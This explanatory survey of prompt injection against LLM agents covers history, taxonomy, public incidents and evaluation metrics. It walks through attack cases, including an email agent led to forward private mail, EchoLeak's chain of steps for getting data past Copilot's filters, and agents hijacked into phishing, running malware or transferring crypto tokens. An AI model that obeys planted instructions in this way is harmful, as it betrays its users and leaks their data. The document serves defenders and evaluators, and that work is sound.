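# Prompt injection and the testing of language models: metrics, benchmarks and tools

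## What is a prompt injection?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The attacker gives the model text containing instructions they have no authority to give, and the model follows them. The attacker may type the text into a chat window, or leave it in a web page, email or file that the model will read while doing a task for someone else. A few sentences of ordinary English can be enough, so the attacker doesn't have to write code or break into a system.

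In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was given a passage to translate and followed an instruction inside the passage instead. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, called this a security exploit and named it after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. The phrase had appeared on Twitter that May, but Willison's post spread it. In November, Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, examined two forms of the attack against GPT-3: goal hijacking, which replaces the application's task with the attacker's, and prompt leaking, which makes the model reveal the application's instructions. Simple handwritten inputs worked for both. GPT-3's answers also varied from run to run, which even unskilled attackers could exploit.

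In that early work, the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) instead placed instructions in material that an application would fetch on its own. They showed that the attack worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4. Most research on agents now concerns this indirect form of prompt injection.

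### How an agent works

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and produces more tokens. By itself it can only write. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as email, a browser or a command line, over several steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, describe its operation as a loop:

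1. The agent receives a system prompt, in which the application's developer sets out its job, and a request from the user.
2. In some designs it fetches relevant documents from a database.
3. In some designs it writes out its reasoning about what to do next.
4. It generates a tool call, which names a tool and the details to pass to it, for example "read the ten newest emails".
5. The surrounding software executes the call.
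6. The result goes back into the agent's context, the running text that the model works from, and the loop returns to step 2.

The trouble starts at step 6, because the developer's instructions, the user's request, the fetched documents, the agent's earlier reasoning and the result of every tool call all end up in the same running text. A conventional program can keep inputs for different purposes separate, but an agent has one context, with markers that label its parts, and the model produces each new step from all of it.

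### The missing boundary

Developers do intend some parts of that text to outrank others. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compiles the intended order from several vendors' documents. The model trainer's hard rules come first, then the system prompts of the platform and the application developer, then the user's messages. Tool results, web pages, retrieved documents, uploaded files and text that the user quotes have no authority. The vendors differ on some details, such as how much weight the model's own earlier turns carry, but agree that lower-ranking text must not override higher-ranking text, however official it sounds.

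Nothing in the model enforces this order. Training makes a model more likely to respect it, and the markers tell the model which part is which, but the model may give the markers less weight than their designers intended. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured this using the model's internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers (user, tool result, the model's own reasoning and so on) and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to identify from the activations which marker surrounded a token. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the marker's effect on the activations.

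They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model. When passages of the model's own reasoning were correctly marked, the probe gave an average probability of 85% that they were reasoning. The figure was 83% with every marker removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user markers. In that last case, the probe gave a probability of only 2% that the passages came from the user, so the style of the text outweighed its label. Those exact figures come from one conversation, and the method needs access to a model's activations, which outsiders do not have for closed models. But Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models, and the measure also tracked behavior. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe showed the least confusion about roles to 70% where it showed the most.

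### Why the comparison with SQL injection breaks down

SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting whatever a visitor typed into a prewritten one. If the visitor types a piece of SQL where the site expected a name, the database may run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterized query, in which the site sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text only as a value, even if it contains SQL.

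In his first post, Willison hoped that language models might get something similar, with separate inputs for instructions and data. A variant of GPT-3 already accepted two such inputs, but injections in the data input still worked. In April 2023 he added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture of language models.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre came to a similar view in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, explains that a database treats commands and values as distinct, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can mark the data, train the model to favor real instructions, or scan for attacks. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but they don't create a rule that the model cannot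 break. David C therefore prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program into using privileges that they lack themselves. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so its owners can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does.

An agent also differs from a database in that it often has to follow instructions in the data it reads, whereas a database does not need to treat a value as a command. Wang and colleagues point to tasks in which the agent must follow a configuration file, or choose between two actions depending on what it finds. A user who asks an agent to set up a project according to its instructions file has authorized it to act on that file, within limits that the user probably never spelled out. Strictly separating instructions from data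 would block such tasks along with the attacks.

Some designs enforce limits from outside the model by restricting which actions an agent can take and where data can flow. Damianakis and Psounis note that even the strongest of these guarantees cover only certain kinds of attack and do not remove the confusion inside the model. They report broad agreement, as of October 2026, that people can contain prompt injection but cannot solve it in practice.

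### An attack on an inbox

*Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a collection of posts, uses the example of an email assistant several times. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the morning's email. The agent has one tool that reads messages and another that sends them. It calls the reading tool, which adds the text of ten messages to its context, below the user's request. One of the messages, from a stranger, contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward private messages to an outside address.

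The model must now produce its next step from a text that contains two requests. If it writes the summary, perhaps with a warning about the strange message, the attack has failed. But it may instead generate a call to the sending tool, which the surrounding software will execute because the call looks just like one the user might have wanted.

Summarizing the mail is the user task here, and forwarding the messages is the injected task. The attacker's position is weak for a computer crime. The attacker knows the victim's address and guesses that an assistant reads the mail, but has no password and cannot see the system prompt or the agent's replies. The only feedback is whether forwarded mail arrives. The attacker can try again with another message, but each attempt leaves a message in the inbox that the user might notice. If one attempt works, a stranger has the user's private correspondence,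 and the user may still receive a good summary and suspect nothing. Greshake and colleagues described a worse version, in which the assistant also sends the planted text to other people, whose assistants then read it.

The harm a prompt injection can do depends mostly on the model's tools. In a translation program with no access to private data, it might produce a silly poem. David C advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. David C also cites a principle from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent built that way could still summarize a stranger's email, but it could not send anything while doing so.

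### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model, usually to override the instructions of the application's developer. In an indirect one, the attacker plants the text in a web page, email, file or tool result that the model reads, as in the inbox example. A direct attacker sees each answer and can rephrase at once, while an indirect attacker often can't see the model's answers. Direct injections tend to harm the developer, and indirect ones tend to harm the user.

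Some attacks are hard to classify as direct or indirect. Greshake and colleagues describe a user who copies text from an attacker's website into a chatbot, so the planted instruction arrives in the user's own message. Researchers also disagree about how to classify attacks through retrieved documents. Damianakis and Psounis treat an instruction planted in such a document as indirect injection, while Wang and colleagues put attacks through retrieval databases in a separate "supply-chain" category, along with attacks through training data.

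A jailbreak is an attempt by a model's user to make it produce content that its developer forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. Damianakis and Psounis define jailbreaks by their goal, which is to get past the model's safety training, and prompt injections by their method, which is to override instructions that the model should have trusted. A customer who makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor has carried out an injection but not a jailbreak, because no safety rule forbids naming a competitor. Using a sentimental story to coax forbidden content out of a model that has no application instructions to override is a jailbreak but not an injection. An attack can also be both. Willison points out that chat products often put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them.

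Prompt injection and jailbreaking are "often conflated", according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which separates them by what the attacker wants. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, count a chat jailbreak as a prompt injection when the user's text imitates a more privileged role. According to Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, a widely used list of security risks from the nonprofit OWASP also groups the two together. Damianakis and Psounis surveyed more than twenty datasets and found that none had a standard set of attack categories.

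Confusing prompt injection with jailbreaking has practical consequences. Willison warned in 2024 that a product sold as a prompt injection detector, but trained on jailbreaks, might block a request for a napalm recipe and let through an email containing instructions to forward the latest sales figures. A user could reasonably ask an assistant to forward those figures, so the request is an attack only because of who makes it. A test made up of requests for forbidden content therefore reveals little about how an agent would handle such an email.

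### Evaluations and safeguards

An evaluation measures how a system behaves, before release or during use. A safeguard acts on live traffic to prevent or limit harm. To evaluate the email agent, testers might fill a dummy mailbox, plant an instruction in one message, run the summary task many times and measure how often the agent forwards the mail (the attack success rate). The owner learns more about the agent this way, but the test does not make it safer. A safeguard for the same agent might be a detector that scans each message before the agent reads it, or a rule that holds any email to an unfamiliar address until the user approves it. David C puts more trust in fixed rules like the latter, which do not depend on a language model's judgment.

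The same program can be both a safeguard and the subject of a test. For example, a detector may screen real mail, and researchers may also measure how many attacks it misses. A test result therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the testers attacked a model alone or a complete product with its safeguards switched on.

Companies tend to describe evaluation, safeguards and changes to the model together. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025, its security chief Dane Stuckey listed extensive red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), training that rewards the model for ignoring malicious instructions, and new systems to detect and block attacks. Red-teaming is a form of evaluation, the training changes the model, and the detection and blocking systems are safeguards. Stuckey still called prompt injection an unsolved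 problem.

Monitoring can both measure a system in use and protect it. David C recommends that operators log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries and failed calls may reveal an early one. The logs protect the system only if a person or program responds to them in time.

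## Why did prompt injection make security a standard part of LLM evaluation?

When the first prompt injections circulated in 2022, researchers tested language models mainly for what they knew and how well they wrote, using exam questions with known answers or asking people to rate summaries for fluency. HELM, a broad test that Stanford researchers launched that November, covered accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to problems such as typos, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Developers also tried to make their models produce forbidden content before release, and by 2023 some were bringing in outside experts to help.

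In tests like these, a person makes requests of a model and an evaluator judges the text it returns. Prompt injection adds a third party, the attacker, and the damage may not show in the text. In the inbox example, the agent could forward the private messages and still write a summary that scores well on accuracy, fluency and toxicity.

### From bad answers to bad actions

A person can ignore a strange answer from a chatbot, but an agent with its user's logins can send money or delete files before anyone reads its output.

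OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) includes a demonstration with a simulated victim. The attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for the browser agent. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email, follows the instructions, and sends the user's resignation to the CEO instead of writing the reply.

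In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published experiments with more damaging tasks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how CAISI's staff extended AgentDojo, an open-source test from ETH Zurich in which agents work with simulated email, banking, travel and chat tools. They added injected tasks such as running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a tailored phishing message to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent, which ran on a Claude model from October 2024, frequently carried out all three kinds of task.

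At least one such attack has led to a theft. In May 2026, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker sent an encoded message over X to two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, which then transferred tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000 out of a cryptocurrency wallet. The OECD's incident monitor generates its summaries with AI, so the details may be unreliable. The attacker messaged the agents directly instead of planting text for them to find, so the theft is closer to direct injection than to the inbox attack.

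### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of indirect injection in a major product caused no known loss. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files that they have permission to open. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found that an outsider could steal this material by sending a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and its entry in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack in detail. In outline, it went as follows:

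1. The attacker emails an employee. The message contains instructions for Copilot but reads like an ordinary business request to a person, and Microsoft's injection detector does not flag it.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot fetches the email along with internal documents, and all of it enters the model's context.
3. The model follows the planted instructions and puts sensitive details from its context into a web address in its answer. A filter that removes outside links misses this one because of how it is written.
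4. The employee's software loads the address automatically, as it would load a picture. A further rule blocks unfamiliar sites, but a Microsoft service on the approved list relays the request, and the data reaches the attacker.

The employee did not have to click on anything, and the attacker needed to know no more than the stranger in the inbox example.

Aim privately reported the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public on June 11, 2025. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, but that word is too strong for a researchers' demonstration. Willison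 (2025) considered it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

EchoLeak got past Microsoft's detector, link filter and list of approved sites because each had a gap and one attack could exploit them all. According to Reddy and Gujral, each of these defenses would have stopped a cruder attack. Testing the model alone would have missed the last step, which happened in the surrounding software, and checking Copilot's answers for toxic or forbidden content would have found nothing wrong.

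### Planted instructions on the open web

In spring 2026 several groups looked for injections that people had planted on public websites. The most complete count is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), which searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public web archive Common Crawl, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. More than half of the 27,860 matches were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection. That left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Results from two other search services raised the total to about 15,400.

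Website operators had placed about four-fifths of the Common Crawl instructions on their own sites, and most of the people who planted instructions were not trying to steal anything. Across the whole collection, roughly 4,000 instructions were meant to stop AI systems from using a site's content, 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation.

Khodayari and colleagues then took 100 of these instructions and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models reading plain text, and the closed commercial models averaged 0.6%. Some of the low rates overstate the models' resistance, because long pages in their original code often overloaded the smaller models before they could produce a summary. In six runs,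 a model warned about the instruction and followed it anyway. The experiment measured only how often models without tools followed ordinary planted text while summarizing, so it can't show how often a complete agent would take a harmful action.

Google searched several editions of the same archive and sorted the matches with Gemini, then with human reviewers. Its researchers found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and instructions to keep AI agents away. A small number of the injections aimed to steal data or delete files, and these were mostly crude. Google saw little use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not say how many there were.

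Security companies described the threat in stronger terms. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research group, reports that attackers are actively "weaponizing" web-based injection. In its data, 28.6% of planted instructions sought to make a model produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past AI content moderation. The total is unpublished, and the percentages describe the attackers' aims, whether or not they succeeded. Unit 42 also found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. It knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against an ad checker in use.

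Forcepoint, another security company, published ten examples in April 2026. They ranged from a consultant's plug for his own services to an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. The month before, Unit 42 had described a planted instruction with the same sum and payment service, so the two companies may have found the same text.

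None of these searches identified a victim. They establish that people are planting instructions, some intending harm, and that the known examples are mostly simple. They can't show that harm is rare, because Common Crawl leaves out private inboxes, shared documents and most social media, so an attack like EchoLeak would leave no trace in a web archive. A careful attacker can also show the planted text only to AI agents.

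### What OWASP, CAISI and the NCSC did

OWASP has ranked prompt injection first in all three editions of its list of security risks for LLM applications. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition in August, with contributions from hundreds of security specialists, and used incident data for the first time. The project gathered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incident data counted for a quarter of the ranking and the specialists' vote for the other three-quarters, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

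Prompt injection ranked much higher in the vote than in the incident data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers tried, if victims failed to notice, or if companies quietly fixed flaws on their own servers. The incident data alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The ranking does show that specialists treated prompt injection as the leading risk well before they had a record of losses to support that view.

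CAISI also worked on how to measure prompt injection. In experiments published in January 2025, the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of attempts against the agent tested. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the best succeeded in 81%. CAISI concluded that evaluators must keep updating their attacks, because a system that resists known attacks can still have weaknesses specific to it.

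Later models are also vulnerable to prompt injection. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not consistently safer. A buyer therefore can't infer a model's resistance to injection from its scores on other benchmarks, which is a good reason to test for it separately.

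CAISI has since made hijacking part of its assessments of particular models. It found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were easier than leading US models to trick into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also asked companies how they measure their agents' security, as it prepares guidelines and evaluation methods.

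In a December 2025 article for people who build and own LLM systems, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares prompt injection with SQL injection. He recalls that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. Better defaults made the flaw rare only after a decade of break-ins. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software, and he tells security teams to be wary of any product whose seller promises to "stop" prompt injection.

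### Why measure a flaw that nobody can remove?

A reviewer can check whether a website uses parameterized queries to prevent SQL injection, but no equivalent check can show that an agent is safe from prompt injection. The agent's owner therefore has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, David C advises, the job may be a poor use for a language model. To decide, the owner needs some estimate of how often attacks succeed and how much damage they could do. That estimate goes out of date whenever the developer changes the model, the owner adds a tool or attackers learn new techniques.

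In December 2025, OpenAI argued for continual testing because prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It therefore trained a language model to attack its own browser agent. This attacker tests an injection in a simulator and revises it based on the agent's reasoning and actions before committing to a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked. It had just released an updated agent in response to a new class of attack discovered this way. Google's security team takes a similar view. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

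There are two good objections to relying on measurement. First, a reassuring number can be wrong. Anyone who had relied on CAISI's 11% figure would have badly underestimated what a determined attacker could do. Second, owners may gain more by limiting what an agent can do than by measuring how easily it is fooled. OWASP advises designers to assume that the model will eventually follow an attacker's instructions and to restrict its actions accordingly. If an agent that reads strangers' emails cannot send anything out, its owner has much less reason to care whether it resists 95% or 99% of attacks.

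But restrictions need testing too. EchoLeak got past a rule meant to control where data could go, and Copilot had no email-sending tool to misuse. Many users also want an agent that both reads and sends mail. Measurement is therefore still needed, but it has to cover the whole product, including its tools and permissions.

### How much does prompt injection explain?

Developers had other reasons to add safety tests. Jailbreaks embarrassed them from the start, and governments and researchers worried that models might help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Children began using chatbots in large numbers, and legislators began to write rules. These concerns would have led to a good deal of safety testing even without prompt injection.

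One way to separate the causes is to ask which measures evaluators would still want if models took instructions only from their own users.

| Measure | Most plausible driver | Part played by prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of forbidden requests | Jailbreaks and developers' content rules | Little |
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Fear of misuse by users | Little |
| Safety of conversations with minors | Child safety | Little |
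| Attack success rate on injected tasks | Prompt injection | The main reason to measure it |
| Utility under attack | Prompt injection | The main reason to measure it |
| Success over repeated attempts | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Shared |
| False positive rate of detectors | Spam filtering and content moderation | A new use for an old measure |

Prompt injection best explains why evaluations include measures that assume the attacker is someone other than the user. One is the attack success rate on injected tasks, which does not apply to jailbreak tests because the user is the attacker in those tests. Another is utility under attack, the share of user tasks that the agent still completes during an attack.

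The word "security" can refer to two kinds of tests. Developers' reports often include tests of whether a model can find software flaws or break into a network. These measure what a malicious user could do with the model, and prompt injection has little to do with why they exist. Prompt injection is the reason for the other kind, which tests whether an outsider can turn a model against its user. Some developers now report these tests in their system cards.

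Regulation explains the pressure to test better than it explains the choice of measures. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. A developer could respond with jailbreak tests, injection tests or both, so the law doesn't explain why a tester would plant an instruction in one of the messages in a dummy mailbox.

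EchoLeak and the searches for planted instructions came too late to have started the testing, though they probably helped to spread it. OWASP put prompt injection at the top of its first list in 2023, and AgentDojo was available in 2024. CAISI published its hijacking experiments in January 2025, five months before the public heard of EchoLeak and more than a year before the searches. Demonstrations by researchers such as Greshake and colleagues came early enough to have started the testing.

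More than any rival risk, the spread of agents complicates the claim that prompt injection made security a standard part of LLM evaluation. Prompt injection was already public in 2022, but for a while it changed little about how most people evaluated chatbots. It became urgent once models could send emails and run programs. But agents would have needed tests of their actions anyway, because they can delete the wrong file or buy the wrong thing without any attacker. OWASP's 2026 list moved "excessive agency", its name for giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs, from sixth place to third. The spread of agents therefore better explains why evaluators began to check actions as well as words, although prompt injection explains why they added an attacker to the test.

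## What numbers describe resistance to prompt injection?

A test run of the email agent can end in four ways, because the agent may or may not finish the user task and may or may not carry out the injected task.

| | Injected task not done | Injected task done |
|---|---|---|
| **User task done** | Writes the summary, forwards nothing | Writes the summary and forwards the mail |
| **User task not done** | Stops, or writes nothing useful | Forwards the mail, writes no summary |

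The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of runs in the right-hand column, and utility under attack is the share in the upper row. Clean utility comes from separate runs of the same user tasks with no planted text. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defined all three for agents, but later researchers have changed the details. *AgentDojo* counts a run towards utility under attack only if the agent finishes the user task without harmful side effects, which is the upper left cell alone. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) counts the whole upper row. An agent that always writes a good summary and always forwards the mail would score 0% under *AgentDojo*'s definition and 100% under *RAISED*'s.

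### The formulas

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| ASR per attempt | successful attempts ÷ all attempts |
| ASR per scenario | scenarios with at least one success ÷ all scenarios |
| ASR at k | probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over scenarios |
| Clean utility | user tasks completed with no attack ÷ runs with no attack |
| Utility under attack | user tasks completed during an attack ÷ runs with an attack |
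| True positive rate (TPR) | injected texts flagged ÷ all injected texts |
| False positive rate (FPR) | harmless texts flagged ÷ all harmless texts |
| Precision | injected texts flagged ÷ all texts flagged |

The last three describe a detector, and the others describe an agent with whatever safeguards the testers left on.

Suppose testers make 10 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 12 attempts succeed, all in the same 3 scenarios. The attack success rate (ASR) is 3% per attempt (12 of 400) and 7.5% per scenario (3 of 40). The per-scenario figure can rise but not fall as testers make more attempts, so it means little without the number of attempts. Here it is effectively an estimate of ASR at 10, the share of scenarios in which at least one of 10 attempts succeeds.

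Testers can use the same data to calculate ASR at smaller values of k. If c of the n attempts in a scenario succeeded, the chance that k attempts chosen at random include at least one success is 1 − C(n−c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, ASR at 3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The testers then average this over all the scenarios.

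### Low ASR, useless agent

An agent that does nothing has an ASR of zero. Dhouib and colleagues therefore call it essential to report both kinds of utility alongside ASR, since a model that stops calling tools gives attacks fewer chances to succeed but also fails at its job.

Working safeguards can have a milder form of this problem. Dhouib and colleagues tested Gemma, an open model from Google, on AgentDojo with and without PromptGuard 2, a detector from Meta. The detector cut ASR from 39.5% to 16.1%. Clean utility stayed at 84.5%, but utility under attack fell from 64.0% to 42.9%, a drop that a test without attacks would not have shown. An attacker who can't hijack such an agent may still be able to stop it from working, so Debenedetti and colleagues treat utility under attack as a measure of resistance to denial of service.

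*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared eight existing defenses using GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. MELON had the lowest attack success rate (ASR), 1.6% against 28.8% for the undefended agent. But it reduced clean utility from 92.5% to 65.0% and utility under attack from 38.4% to 10.9%. It also blocked at least one action in 35% of the runs that contained no attack.

Weng and colleagues combine security and usefulness in one score, (1 − ASR) × clean utility. The do-nothing agent rightly gets zero, and MELON gets 64.0%, slightly below the 65.9% of the agent with no defense. However, an agent with 100% utility and 50% ASR gets the same score as one with 50% utility and 0% ASR, and few people would consider them equal if the agent had access to their bank account. The score also leaves out utility under attack. The researchers' own defense, ARGUS, came first with 84.2%,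 although its utility under attack was 34.1%, slightly below that of the undefended agent. Reporting ASR, clean utility and utility under attack separately avoids both problems.

A model can also have a low ASR because it is incompetent. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker ones often failed at the injected task even when the injection worked. This pattern did not appear in the 2026 competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Among its 13 models, those with higher scores on a hard science test had slightly lower ASR, but the correlation was too weak to distinguish from chance.

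### One competition, two success rates

This was the public hijacking contest that NIST also described. A participant could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and only then decide whether to submit it for judging. After the organizers removed duplicates, the data contained 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. That gives two success rates:

- 8,648 ÷ 271,588 = 3.2% of attempts
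- 8,648 ÷ 67,634 = 12.8% of submissions

Dziemian and colleagues define ASR the first way, and their 3.2% means that participants needed about 31 tries for each success. Participants discarded three-quarters of their attempts before submission, probably mostly because the agent had visibly ignored the injection. The 12.8% success rate among submitted attempts therefore depends a good deal on how well participants could recognize a success and how strict the judges were. The 3.2% has a smaller flaw, since it counts an unsubmitted attempt as a failure even if the judges would have passed it.

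Resistance can also be measured by the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, the lowest rate in the contest, but participants found at least one that worked in 13 of its 37 scenarios, or 35%. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of attempts, the highest rate, and at least one worked in each of the 37 scenarios. Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Opus by attempts, but less than three times as vulnerable by scenarios. The attempt rate is more useful to someone who expects an attacker to get one or two tries, while the scenario rate better reflects the risk from a patient attacker with thousands of tries.

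### From one attempt to fifteen

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

ASR at k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A success rate over many attempts can't be compared with a rate for one attempt, because repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time, which has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a jailbreak study for making this kind of comparison. The study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but its method had 392 attempts at each request and the rival had one. Chouldechova and colleagues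 compare this to judging two medical treatments by the two-year survival rate for one and the three-year rate for the other.

The formula can also be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for several models on a fixed attack set that the security company Gray Swan built from its competitions. The earlier Claude Fable 5 had an ASR of 0.6% at one attempt, 4.9% at 10 and 6.5% at 15. From the 0.6% rate, the formula gives 5.8% at 10 attempts and 8.6% at 15. Rounding can't explain the gap, since even a true rate of 0.55% would give 7.9% at 15.

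The likely explanation is that the chance of success differs between scenarios. Imagine 100 scenarios, of which 88 never give way and 12 give way in 5% of attempts. The average over all of them is 0.6%, the same as before, but the later figures are lower:

| Attempts | Every scenario at 0.6% | 12 scenarios at 5%, 88 at zero | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
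| 15 | 8.6% | 6.4% | 6.5% |

In the uneven case, extra attempts on the 88 resistant scenarios always fail, and many successes in the other 12 come in scenarios the attacker has already broken. ASR at k therefore can't exceed 12%, whereas in the even case it approaches 100% as k grows.

The split of 12 and 88 is invented, and other uneven splits would fit about as well. If scenario i has its own probability pᵢ, ASR at k is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over the scenarios. Whenever the probabilities differ and k is greater than 1, this average is lower than the value the simple formula gives for the average probability.

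In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1's resistance to prompt injection varied by setting and by scenario. On the same attack set, ASR at 15 was 4.1% in scenarios where the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. In a separate coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26% of all attempts, and at least once in 31 of the scenarios. In the other nine, all 200 attempts failed. If every attempt had a 9.26% chance of success, the probability of that happening in a given scenario would be about four in a billion.

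Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this unevenness into a forecast. They assume that the success probabilities for different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large k this gives

ASR at k ≈ 1 − c × k^(−α), where c = Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)

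and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter α sets how quickly the remaining resistance wears away. At α = 0.4, an attacker who makes ten times as many attempts leaves about 40% of the previously unbroken cases still unbroken. A smaller α means that more cases have a success probability near zero, so ASR climbs more slowly. In jailbreak tests, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict ASR at 1,000, and were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

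A ranking of attacks by their success on one attempt may not hold at 15 attempts. Feng and colleagues found that one jailbreak method did worse than another on the first try against GPT-4.1-mini but had a higher success rate by the fifteenth. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect in Llama 2, an old open model, when they raised its temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Over most of the range, success on a single try stayed near 20%, while success within 49 tries rose. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but more went from practically no chance to a small one, and a small chance on each try adds up over 49 tries.

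All of this assumes that the attacker doesn't learn. An adaptive attacker who studies each failure may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first, and the simple formula can then give a figure that is too low rather than too high.

### What a clean result proves

Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 as a browser agent in 110 scenarios, with 10 attempts in each. With the product's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded, so the measured ASR is 0%, but the true rate could be higher.

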